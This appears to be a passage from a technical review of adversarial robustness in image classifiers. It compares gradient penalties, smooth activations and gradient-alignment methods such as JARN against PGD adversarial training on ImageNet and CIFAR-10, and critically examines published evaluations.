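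They started from a Swin-B, a base-size Swin Transformer, already trained on ordinary images, and trained it for 100 more epochs. This took about a week on eight graphics cards, compared with three weeks for the full 300 epochs. For comparison, they also trained the same starting network with three-step PGD at 4/255, using the best published recipe at the time. The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

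| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalized Swin Transformer is much more robust than Finlay and Oberman's best ImageNet network. At 2/255, its top prediction was correct for 66% of images, while the true class was among the older network's top five predictions for only 47%. The penalty doesn't explain the whole difference, because the newer network and its training recipe were also better.

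At the two smaller radii, the penalized network's accuracy is within about a point of the PGD-trained network's. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that PGD training with a smaller ε might widen these gaps. Both networks' accuracies are multiples of 0.02 points, which suggests that they were measured on 5,000 test images, with a sampling error of up to 1.4 points either way. Only the 4.5-point gap at 4/255 is clearly larger than this error.

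The gap nearly quadruples between 2/255 and 4/255. One would expect this if the penalized network's loss curves more as the attacker moves away from the image, because the rise due to curvature grows with the square of the distance. Still, under PGD with 100 steps, the penalized network stayed within 10 points of the PGD-trained network at every radius up to 32/255.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a similar pattern on MNIST. Its method computes small adversarial perturbations from a linear approximation of the network and uses them in a regularizer. The resulting networks matched 40-step PGD training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's length and three-step training up to 2%, but fell behind at larger sizes. The method and the images are very different, so this is not a replication.

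A heavier penalty narrowed the gap on ImageNet. After 30 more epochs with weights of 0.6 and 1.4, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%, a point below the PGD-trained network. The penalty's main advantage over PGD training is therefore speed. Each batch took 1.85 seconds, compared with 2.94 for three-step PGD training and 0.75 for ordinary training.

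The comparison with the best networks also depends on size. Swin-L, a larger adversarially trained network, reached 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack in the same study, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not train a penalized network of that size.

Applying the penalty to altered images brought only small gains. Ten epochs of fine-tuning with random noise added to the images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.66% to 52.04%. Fine-tuning the PGD-trained network for one epoch with the penalty on PGD images gave 56.49%, slightly above PGD training alone. These results suggest that once a network has a small gradient on clean images, penalizing the gradient at random nearby points adds little.

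### Swapping the activation

The difference between the Swin Transformer and earlier penalized networks could come from many things besides its activations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore took an ordinary ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with one of two smooth activations:

- GELU computes z · Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution.
- SiLU computes z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

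Both functions are close to zero for very negative inputs and close to z for large positive ones, but they bend gradually in between. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so the researchers fine-tuned the smooth networks for three epochs, and did the same with the ReLU network to keep the comparison fair. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs, using either the penalty, weighted equally with the loss, or three-step PGD. The accuracies below are for ε = 4/255.

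| Training | Activation | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| PGD, 3 steps | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| PGD, 3 steps | GELU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| PGD, 3 steps | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty, but by only 1 point with PGD training. This suggests that something about ReLU interferes with the penalty in particular, because if smooth activations made any network more robust, both kinds of training should have benefited about equally.

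The ReLU result is a failure of optimization, not an example of gradient masking. The network classifies only 17% of clean images correctly, so it has little apparent robustness that a stronger attack could prove false. About 40% of the images it classifies correctly are still classified correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 50% for the GELU network. The penalty evidently made the ReLU network less sensitive but also much worse at classifying images.

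Gradient penalties don't always fail on ReLU networks. Srinivas and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-100 that made a ReLU network much more robust to small perturbations, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Finlay and Oberman's exact penalty also left a usable network, although it gave little robustness. In the ImageNet comparison, the ReLU network collapsed at a penalty strength chosen to match an attack of 4/255. A weaker penalty or a different learning rate might have preserved more of its accuracy, but the published comparison uses one setting for all three activations.

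### What the weight update leaves out

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that a ReLU network's gradient is not differentiable everywhere. Taylor's theorem, which would otherwise let us predict how a small change in the weights affects the penalty, may then not apply, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty.

A single unit shows more exactly what goes wrong. Suppose it computes 2 · max(0, x + b), where x is the input and b is a trainable bias. Its slope with respect to x is 2 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If b is zero and the training inputs are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the unit is on for half of them, and its average slope is 1. Lowering b to −1 turns the unit off for another 5% of the inputs and reduces the average slope to 0.9. A penalty on the slope should therefore push b down.

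But the software computes the derivative separately for each input. On either side of the kink, a tiny change in b does not change the slope, so the derivative is zero for every input. The average is therefore also zero, while the correct value is 0.1. More training images would not help, because the error is systematic, not random.

If GELU replaces the ReLU, the slope changes gradually as x + b passes through zero. Inputs near that point now have a nonzero derivative, and the average over all inputs is 0.1, the correct value. GELU therefore provides information for training that is missing with the ReLU, although the two units compute almost the same function over most of the range.

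With ReLU, the penalty can still reduce the slope by shrinking the factor of 2, but this also weakens any useful signal the unit carries. The penalty's update leaves out the benefit of turning the unit off for some images. This may be why a strong penalty reduced clean accuracy so much. When the penalty is weak, the missing part of the update matters less because the ordinary loss dominates training.

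### Tests of the missing term

Further evidence for this explanation comes from physics. Rowan (2025), in *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning*, trained small networks to solve a differential equation by minimizing an energy. The energy includes the squared derivative of the network's output with respect to its input, much like a squared gradient penalty. Training found the solution with 50 tanh units, which are smooth, but not with 50 ReLUs. The ReLU network could represent the solution, since it fitted the correct values well when Rowan trained it on them directly.

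Rowan compared the derivatives from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with ones worked out by hand. The derivatives with respect to the input alone and the weights alone were correct, but the mixed derivative, which measures how a weight affects the input slope, lacked the spike at the kink. When Rowan started the ReLU network at the correct solution, training moved it to the same bad solution as before.

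Either of two changes fixed the failure. One was to square the ReLU, which removes the jump in slope. The other kept the ReLU but estimated the weight updates from finite differences in the energy, and the network then reached an energy close to that of the correct solution. Because this second change left the network and the objective the same, the faulty updates must have caused the failure. The test problem had only one input dimension, though, and did not involve robustness.

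Dauphin and colleagues ran a similar test on full-size image networks, but they penalized the gradient with respect to the weights and measured clean accuracy instead of robustness. Without the penalty, ReLU and GELU versions of a ResNet-50 both reached 76.8% on ImageNet. As they strengthened the penalty, the GELU network improved up to a point, while the ReLU network got worse.

They then changed only the second derivative that the software uses. An "augmented" ReLU has the same outputs and first derivatives as a normal one, but its second derivative is a narrow bump around zero. With it, the penalized ReLU network nearly matched the GELU network. A "diminished" GELU, whose second derivative they set to zero, did about as badly as ReLU. The shape of the activation therefore cannot explain the difference in this case. Nobody has reported the same swap with a penalty on the input gradient,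 which would be the most direct test of why the ImageNet networks behaved so differently.

The missing term also helps explain why Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty worked better on a ReLU network than their exact penalty. The weight update for the finite-difference penalty uses only first derivatives of the loss at two separate images, so it never requires the second derivative of a ReLU. Dauphin and colleagues make the same point about sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that works with both ReLU and GELU and flattens the loss with respect to the weights by taking a finite step.

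Experiments by Dauphin and colleagues also suggest why Finlay and Oberman's shortest finite-difference steps did so badly. The experiments used a version of GELU, z · Φ(βz), which approaches ReLU as β grows. When β is large, the second derivative is almost always near zero but occasionally very large, which makes the penalty's updates erratic. Networks with a very large β did even worse under the penalty than ReLU networks. A finite difference over a tiny step has the same problem because it also turns ReLU's kinks into rare but very large updates.

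### Smooth activations are not enough

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that accuracy crashed on smooth networks too when the initial learning rate was too high or the optimizer did not adapt its step sizes.

The problem is that the gradient is very large when training begins. An ordinary Swin-B had an average L1 gradient norm of 3,892, about a hundred times that of an adversarially trained one. At ε = 4/255, this norm implies a rise in loss of at least 61, whereas guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a loss of 6.9. The penalty therefore far exceeds the classification loss at first, then shrinks rapidly as the network becomes less sensitive.

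Adam, the optimizer they recommend, divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. This keeps the updates at a reasonable size while the penalty falls by orders of magnitude. They also started with a learning rate of 0.00001 and raised the penalty's coefficient gradually over the first five epochs. For the Swin Transformer, they halved the peak learning rate used in PGD training. They suggest that earlier attempts at gradient penalties may have failed partly because they lacked these precautions. But they give no accuracies for the runs that crashed, so it is hard to tell how much of the earlier failures was due to the optimizer and how much to ReLU.

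Adversarial training can be just as sensitive to the optimizer as gradient penalties are. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares optimizers on vision transformers and reports that AdamW, a common variant of Adam, was unstable. After max-norm training with AdamW, ViT-L, a network with 303 million parameters, performed close to random guessing even with a reduced learning rate, so an adaptive optimizer does not guarantee success. Muon, a newer optimizer, remained relatively stable.

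The smoothest activation is not always the best. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and varied how sharply the activation bends. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. They argue that below this range the network is too close to linear to fit the data well, and that above it the loss curves too sharply with respect to the weights.

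Standard GELU and SiLU have maximum second derivatives of only about 0.8 and 0.5. By this measure, their curvature is too low for the best results in adversarial training, but a gradient penalty may need lower curvature to keep its updates steady. Yu and colleagues did not test gradient penalties and trained each setting only once, so the best activation for a penalized network is still unknown.

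### Could the ImageNet robustness be masking?

The PGD, AutoAttack and transfer tests in the previous section are evidence against gradient masking. The penalized Swin Transformer's accuracy was only 2.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is similar to the gap for adversarially trained networks. For SOAR, a penalty that did mask gradients, the gap was more than 35 points.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also checked whether the attacks had converged. Doubling the iterations from 100 to 200 for every AutoAttack component except Square changed the success rate by 0.02 points. A larger version of AutoAttack, which adds untargeted attacks and takes five times as long, raised the success rate by 0.08 points. If the test set had 5,000 images, these changes amount to one and four images. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as ε grew, as it should. Accuracy was 54% when PGD followed the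 sign of the gradient and 65% when it followed the gradient itself, as expected under a max-norm limit.

These checks make it unlikely that the attacks were too short or that the penalty had disabled only the cross-entropy gradient. They are less informative about errors that every local search would miss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues treat AutoAttack as their adaptive attack, reasoning that their penalty shrinks the cross-entropy gradient while several of AutoAttack's components use another loss or no gradient. That is a good reason to choose AutoAttack, but AutoAttack was not designed for this defense.

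Besides using the boundary attacks and averaged gradients suggested earlier for penalized networks, an attacker could transfer adversarial images from a second network trained with the same penalty. A PGD-trained network is a less suitable source because it may have different weaknesses. Accuracy under Square alone, which they do not report, would show whether gradients help the attacker as much as expected.

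One of their arguments for the importance of small gradients needs a similar caution. They found that the gradient is much smaller on images where a ten-step PGD attack fails than on those where it succeeds. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the average norm was 0.03 where PGD failed and 3,021 where it succeeded. But PGD failed on only 0.25% of images, and AutoAttack broke this network completely, so the small gradients on those few images hampered PGD without making the images safe. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the norms were 11.8 and 86.8, and AutoAttack also failed on most of the images where PGD failed, so the smaller gradient is better evidence of robustness in that network.

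### A weaker baseline on CIFAR-10

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a small image network, trained for 300 epochs. The table gives their results at ε = 8/255. PGD used 50 steps and five random starts.

| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 77.74 | 46.66 | 39.60 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 69.81 | 48.85 | 42.05 |

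The PGD-trained network is a poor baseline for the penalized network, which scores only 2.45 points lower under AutoAttack and 8 points higher on clean images. That tradeoff looks better than the one on ImageNet, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues reached 79.1% clean accuracy and 47.0% under AutoAttack with ten-step PGD training. The penalized network is worse on both measures, trailing by more than 7 points under AutoAttack. Even their single-step GradAlign and ELLE-A networks did better.

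The results table lists the PGD training radius as 4/255, half the attack radius. If the listed radius is correct, the comparison is unfair to PGD training. But the low clean accuracy makes a labeling error more likely, since training at a smaller radius normally preserves more clean accuracy.

Compared with other penalties, 39.60% is a good result, slightly above even the larger of the two CURE networks. The penalized network's accuracy drops 7 points from PGD to AutoAttack, about as much as its PGD-trained counterpart's, so the drop is no particular reason to suspect masking.

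Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues don't state which activation they used in their CIFAR-10 experiment, which limits what we can learn from it about activations. A PreActResNet-18 normally has ReLUs. If they replaced the ReLUs, the result extends their ImageNet finding to small images. If they kept them, a strong gradient penalty can work on a ReLU network, and the collapse of the ReLU ResNet-50 must have depended partly on the dataset or the training recipe.

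## Does shaping the direction of the gradient give robustness?

Shaping the direction of the gradient can make a network more robust, but usually less than adversarial training does, and some versions give no robustness. These methods train a network so that its gradients look like images, as those of robust networks do. The most successful version on ImageNet kept 35% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, compared with 52% for the gradient penalty in the previous section. An earlier method, JARN, kept less than 1% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

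### Gradients that look like the image

The input gradient has one value for each color of each pixel, so researchers can display it as a picture. For an ordinary network, the picture looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that an adversarially trained network's gradient loosely resembles the input image. Researchers call such gradients *perceptually aligned*.

Randomized smoothing, another way to make a classifier robust, produces the same resemblance as adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, changed an image's pixels to raise a network's score for another class. This generally produces a grainy version of the original image with an ordinary network, but something that looks like the other class with an adversarially trained or smoothed one.

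These findings show that robust networks tend to have image-like gradients. The methods in this section rely on the reverse, that giving a network image-like gradients will make it robust.

There is good reason to think that the gradient's direction matters. Suppose images have two pixels, measured relative to mid-gray, and two classes differ only in the first pixel. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ then separate the classes equally well when x₂ is zero. But an image with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0 is 0.5 away from the first classifier's decision boundary and only about 0.05 from the second's. Multiplying either score by a constant changes the length of its gradient but not these distances. A network can therefore reduce a penalty on the gradient's length by rescaling its output, as in the earlier temperature example, but rescaling doesn't change the gradient's direction.

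The known theory gives less support than it might seem to. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, cite a theorem by Etmann and colleagues about the distance to the decision boundary that a linear approximation predicts. If g is the gradient of the gap between the two highest logits, this distance is at most

|x · g| / ‖g‖ + C / ‖g‖

where C is a constant. The first term measures how well the gradient aligns with the image. The theorem puts an upper limit on robustness, so poor alignment can rule out a large distance, but good alignment doesn't guarantee one. Even in a linear classifier, the constant added to the score can place a perfectly aligned image right on the boundary.

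### JARN and its first tests

JARN borrows its method from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network, the *discriminator*, can't tell from real ones. In JARN, the classifier's input gradient takes the place of the generated image. A small adaptor network A first converts the gradient to the range of values found in images. The discriminator D then estimates the probability that a picture is a real training image. The classifier minimizes

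L(x) + λ · log( 1 − D( A( g(x) ) ) )

so it learns to classify images and to produce gradients that fool the discriminator. Chan and colleagues also add random noise to the training images. They found that applying the penalty only in the last quarter of training worked about as well as applying it throughout.

They prove that the penalty reaches its minimum when the adapted gradient equals the image. But the discriminator processes one picture at a time, so the penalty would be just as low if the gradients resembled other training images. The penalty also doesn't constrain the gradient's length, because the adaptor can rescale the gradient.

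The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, as percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 94.0 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 19.7 | 7.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 95.7 | 28.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JARN | 93.9 | 67.2 | 50.0 | 27.6 | 15.5 |
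| FGSM images | 91.7 | 94.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JARN and FGSM images | 84.8 | 65.7 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 46.7 |
| PGD images, 7 steps | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 |

JARN reaches 15.5% without training on adversarial images. Because it also uses random noise, the fair comparison is with noise alone, which JARN beats by 8 points.

### Why the first tests overstated JARN's robustness

JARN, listed under Chan and colleagues in the earlier table, had an accuracy of 0.3% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had retrained the network from the published code, but its clean accuracy was within about 0.1 points of the original's, so a faulty copy is unlikely to explain the low result.

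The PGD attack in the original evaluation of JARN had clearly not converged. Accuracy fell by almost half each time Chan and colleagues doubled the number of steps, and they stopped at 20. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack, which runs for 100 steps, reduced accuracy to 2.1% on its own.

Chan and colleagues checked for gradient masking by testing JARN on adversarial images made to fool other networks. JARN correctly classified 76.7% of the images from a PGD-trained network and 17.4% of those from another JARN network, trained from a different random start. Both figures are higher than its 15.5% accuracy under direct attack, so they concluded that JARN does not rely on masking. They were probably right, because Croce and Hein's gradient-free attack also did far worse than their gradient-based ones. But a transfer test can only show that a network's own gradients are more useful to an attacker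 than another network's. It can't show that the direct attack ran for long enough, and Chan and colleagues had tested JARN, a weak defense, with a weak attack.

JARN's MNIST result is even more suspect. It kept 98.1% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3, less than a percentage point below its clean accuracy. The best of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested at this radius kept 94.0% under AutoAttack, and most of the nine had been specially trained to resist attacks. Masking seems a more likely explanation than record robustness, though only testing JARN with a stronger attack could settle the question.

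Combining JARN with FGSM images is more promising. FGSM training collapsed without JARN but not with it, which suggests that JARN can prevent catastrophic overfitting, as GradAlign does. Each epoch took 294 seconds, compared with 704 for PGD training. But the combined method's accuracy fell by 5 points when the attack was extended from 10 to 20 steps, while the PGD-trained network lost only 1.4, so the combined method's small lead over PGD training might disappear under a longer attack.

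### Pointing the gradient toward another class

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, specify a direction for the gradient instead of leaving a discriminator to judge it. They use *class gradients*, which are the derivatives of each class's logit with respect to the pixels. For every training image x and every class k, they choose a target direction t and minimize

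L(x) + λ · Σₖ [ 1 − cos( ∇zₖ(x), t(x, k) ) ]

where zₖ is the logit of class k. The cosine ignores the length of the gradient, so this penalty acts only on direction.

Three of their targets point from the image x toward a representative r of class k, so that t = r − x. The representative is an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of all images in the class, or the image closest to x in a sample from the class. The fourth target comes from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise and estimates which changes make an image more probable. Ganz and colleagues subtract the estimate for images in general from the estimate for images of class k. By Bayes' rule, the difference is the direction that makes class k more probable given the image. They compute it at a moderate noise level, because too much noise makes the direction irrelevant to the image and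 too little makes it meaningless to a human viewer.

The first experiment with the nearest-neighbor target used points in a plane that all lie on one straight line. An ordinary network and an aligned one both classified every test point correctly. But the ordinary network's decision boundary ran close to the line, and a ten-step PGD attack lowered its accuracy to zero. The aligned network's boundary was further from the line, and its accuracy under the same attack was 75.5%.

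They used AutoAttack on real images, so their results are more reliable than JARN's first tests. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | L2, ε = 0.5 | Max-norm, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Aligned, one image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Aligned, class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Aligned, nearest neighbor | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
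| Aligned, diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| PGD, L2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| PGD, max-norm | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Every target adds real robustness, even a single arbitrary image per class. The claim that the best version is comparable to adversarial training is fair for the L2 attack but not for the max-norm attack, where it trails this study's PGD training by 14 points. That PGD training is also weaker than the ten-step version in earlier sections.

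Ganz and colleagues suggest that alignment does better in the L2 norm because the cosine is a Euclidean measure. The size of the attack probably matters too, since a max-norm perturbation of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. When Ganz and colleagues doubled both limits, the diffusion-aligned network kept 30.4% accuracy in the L2 norm, ahead of both PGD-trained networks, but only 1.9% in the max-norm.

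On other datasets, the comparison depended heavily on how well adversarial training worked. On STL, which has larger images than CIFAR-10 but only 5,000 for training, the diffusion-aligned network kept 43.5% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.3% for max-norm PGD training. But PGD training had lowered clean accuracy from 82.6% to 54.9%, so it was a poor baseline. On CIFAR-100, the aligned network kept 8.2% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 14.6% for PGD training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, the aligned network kept 25.2% accuracy under the L2 attack and 5.5% under the max-norm attack.

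Adding alignment to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy at 8/255 from 43.5% to 45.8%. This is a useful gain, but the published TRADES network, which has the same architecture, did about 7 points better.

### Aligning gradients with edges

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a much simpler target that works on full-size ImageNet. They noticed that robust networks have their largest gradients along the edges in an image, while ordinary networks have theirs in the flat areas. To measure edges, they compute how fast the brightness changes horizontally and vertically at each pixel, then add the squares. For each image, they pick one class at random, favoring classes to which the network assigns higher probability. The penalty is one minus the cosine between the gradient for that class and the edge map.

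A Swin Transformer trained this way had 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. This robust accuracy is about 60% of what PGD training gave, although the training used no adversarial images and no explicit limit on the gradient's length. The paper presents this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The evidence would be stronger if alignment had left the gradient's length unchanged, because shorter gradients could be a side effect of the training and account for some of the gain.

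A network could also satisfy the penalty without changing its decisions. The edge map is the same for every class, so the network could add the same function of the image to every logit, with the function chosen so that its gradient follows the edges. If that gradient were large enough, every class gradient would align with the edges, but the class probabilities would stay the same because all the logits would shift by the same amount. The targets used by Ganz and colleagues are harder to satisfy this way because they differ between classes.

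The network became robust, so it evidently did more than exploit this loophole. But the loophole may explain an oddity in the next table, which shows how strongly the size of the gradient correlates with the edges. The second column of correlations is for the gradient of the loss, which stays the same if you add the same function to every logit.

| Training | AutoAttack | Class gradient and edges | Loss gradient and edges |
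|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge alignment | 35.0 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Gradient penalty | 51.6 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 56.2 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The two correlations are nearly equal for the other three networks. With edge alignment, the loss gradient follows the edges much less closely than the class gradient does.

### The same picture without the robustness

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried two other versions of the edge penalty, and both failed. The first was meant to align the gradient of the loss with the edges, but after 27 epochs training had not reduced the penalty, and the gradients still looked like noise.

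The second version aligned the *saliency map*, which gives the largest absolute derivative at each pixel. This time training lowered the penalty, and the saliency maps looked like the edges of the images, but the network was not robust. Because the saliency map ignores signs, the network had learned gradients whose sign often flips between nearby pixels.

An example with invented numbers shows why the signs matter. Suppose a classifier weights ten pixels along an edge equally, and the classes differ by 0.2 in the average brightness of these pixels. To move an image from the middle of one class to the boundary, an attacker must change each pixel by 0.1, which is over three times the usual 8/255. If the weights instead alternate in sign, the saliency map stays the same, but the classifier responds only to fine alternating patterns, which are faint in natural images. If the classes differ by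 0.01 in this pattern, changing each pixel by 0.005 is enough to reach the boundary.

The network with aligned saliency maps therefore had a low penalty at the training images but was no more robust around them. In the earlier two-pixel ramp example, the gradient at the image did not reveal the dangerous part of the ball. Here the full gradient would have revealed the problem, but the penalty ignored the gradient's signs.

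### What an image-like gradient says about a network

A noisy gradient is a fairly good sign that a network is vulnerable, because robust networks trained in several different ways all have gradients that look like images. An image-like gradient is much weaker evidence of robustness, since AutoAttack fooled the JARN network almost every time even though the network's gradients visibly resembled the images.

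The degree of resemblance is not a reliable measure of robustness either. Ganz and colleagues found that strengthening their penalty made gradients more image-like and networks more robust. But in the edge comparison, the network with the highest class-gradient correlation was the least robust of the three that had any robustness. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, and find that these affect the gradient's appearance and the network's accuracy differently.

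Ganz and colleagues used a more demanding test than looking at the gradient of a single image. They followed the gradient toward another class over a long distance and checked whether features of that class appeared. Their aligned networks passed, although training had shaped the gradients only at the data points. The result depends on the gradient's direction at many points away from the original image, where an attacker would also go. But people judge the result by eye, and the attack follows only one path out of the image, so the test can't replace measuring robust accuracy.

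## What happens to the loss away from the data points?

The loss of a gradient-penalized network can rise faster away from the data points than that of an adversarially trained network, even when the two losses are equally flat at those points. On ImageNet, the difference is small at random points in the perturbation ball and clearer along the direction of an attack. A flat loss also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because the loss can have almost no curvature where the network is confidently wrong.

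### Equally flat at clean images

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues examined how three versions of their Swin Transformer behave inside the ball. Under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, the penalized version keeps 51.6% accuracy and the PGD-trained version keeps 56.1%. In the table, the gradient and curvature are averages over 3,200 clean validation images. Normalized curvature is the largest curvature in any direction divided by the length of the gradient. The last column covers random points in the ball.

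| Training | Gradient (L2) | Largest curvature | Normalized curvature | Linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ | 3.55 × 10⁻³ |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PGD, 3 steps | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 | 0.82 × 10⁻⁵ |

At the clean images, the two robust networks have nearly the same average normalized curvature. It varies so much between images that each average has a sampling error of about 0.03, which is larger than the difference between the two averages. The penalty has no curvature term, yet it lowered curvature as much as PGD training did.

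Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalized network may have overfitted to the clean examples, which would explain why it looks as flat as the PGD-trained network but is less robust. The measurements come from validation images that the network had not trained on, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. The flatness carried over to new photographs but, if the suggestion is right, not to altered versions of them.

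An older comparison has the same limitation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian for a CURE network and an adversarially fine-tuned one, and found that the two curves were very similar. They took this to support the view that low curvature makes networks robust. But the Swin results show that two networks can match in curvature at the clean images but differ in robustness.

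### Random points in the ball

The linearity error in the table is the quantity ELLE penalizes, the squared deviation of the loss from a straight line between two random points in the ball. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues averaged it over 10,000 validation images at ε = 4/255.

The penalized network's average error is 2.3 times the PGD-trained network's, a difference far too large to be due to sampling. But a few images with very large errors dominate these averages. Averaging the logarithms of the errors instead, which gives extreme values less weight, lowers the ratio to about 1.7. The penalized network's loss therefore bends slightly more on a typical image and considerably more on a minority of images.

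All three errors are small in absolute terms. Taking the square root of each average gives a deviation from a straight line of 0.06 for the ordinary network, 0.004 for the penalized one and 0.003 for the PGD-trained one. Yet an attack within the same ball reduces the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. The deviations are small because random changes to the 150,528 pixel values in a 224 × 224 image mostly cancel out. Random points are enough to rank these three networks correctly, but they greatly understate how much bending an attacker can exploit. Finlay and Oberman's ω avoids this by using the largest error instead of the average, although it is much harder to estimate.

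### Along the attack direction

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also followed the loss toward an adversarial example. They attacked 1,000 validation images with five steps of PGD at 4/255, then moved in a straight line from each clean image x to its attacked version x′:

x + t · (x′ − x), with t going from 0 to 1

At points along this line, they measured the loss, the L1 norm of the gradient and the normalized curvature.

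As the input moves away from the clean image, the ordinary network's loss soon exceeds 6.9, the value for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The penalized network has a lower loss than the PGD-trained one very close to the clean image, but a higher loss further out. The two networks' gradients start out nearly equal in length, and then the penalized network's grows faster. Its normalized curvature spikes a short way from the clean image. This measure is the curvature divided by the gradient's length, which is also growing, so the curvature itself must be growing even faster.

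These results are consistent with each other because curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. Extra curvature just outside the clean image makes the loss steeper further out, and the steeper slope leads to a higher loss. The critics of gradient penalties suspected this pattern, with the loss flatter at the data point than around it. But the effect here is moderate, since the PGD-trained network's loss and gradient also rise considerably along the line, and its advantage under AutoAttack is only 4.5 points.

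The measurements have two weaknesses. Five steps of PGD is a fairly weak attack, so the highest loss in the ball may be well above the highest loss on the line. The curvature values are also rough estimates from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian to turn it toward the direction of greatest curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from the gradient and ran only two rounds, so the estimates may be too low. They measured both networks the same way, which makes the comparison between them more trustworthy than the values themselves.

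### Moving the penalty off the clean images

Applying the penalty away from the clean images might help if the loss bends too much there. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried this with Gaussian noise and PGD perturbations and got only small gains. The table gives accuracies in percent, with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Where the penalty acts | Starting network | Added epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
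| Clean images | | | 77.76 | 51.66 |
| Noisy images | Penalized | 10 | 77.84 | 52.04 |
| PGD images | PGD-trained | 1 | 76.62 | 56.49 |
| No penalty | PGD-trained | 0 | 77.20 | 56.12 |

Noise raised robust accuracy by 0.38 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance or from the effect of ten more epochs. The noise was strong enough, since its standard deviation of 4/255 per pixel value puts a noisy image about as far from the clean one, in Euclidean distance, as any adversarial example in the ball can be. The penalty acted at the right distance but in random directions, along which the network was already close to linear.

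The run with the penalty on PGD images reached 56.49%, only 0.37 points above the network it started from, and clean accuracy fell by 0.58 points. PGD training had already brought that starting network to 56.12%, so the run's lead of almost 5 points over the clean-image penalty doesn't isolate the effect of moving the penalty. A better test would start from the network trained with the clean-image penalty and move the penalty to PGD images. Training the PGD-trained network for one more epoch without the penalty would also show whether the extra training alone explains the 0.37-point gain.

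The earlier results for SOAR and LLR suggest that the choice of point can matter a great deal, because both methods depended on attack or search steps to find it. Neither is a pure gradient penalty, so these results don't show how much finding the point this way would improve one. Each attack step also adds computation, which would reduce the penalty's speed advantage over PGD training.

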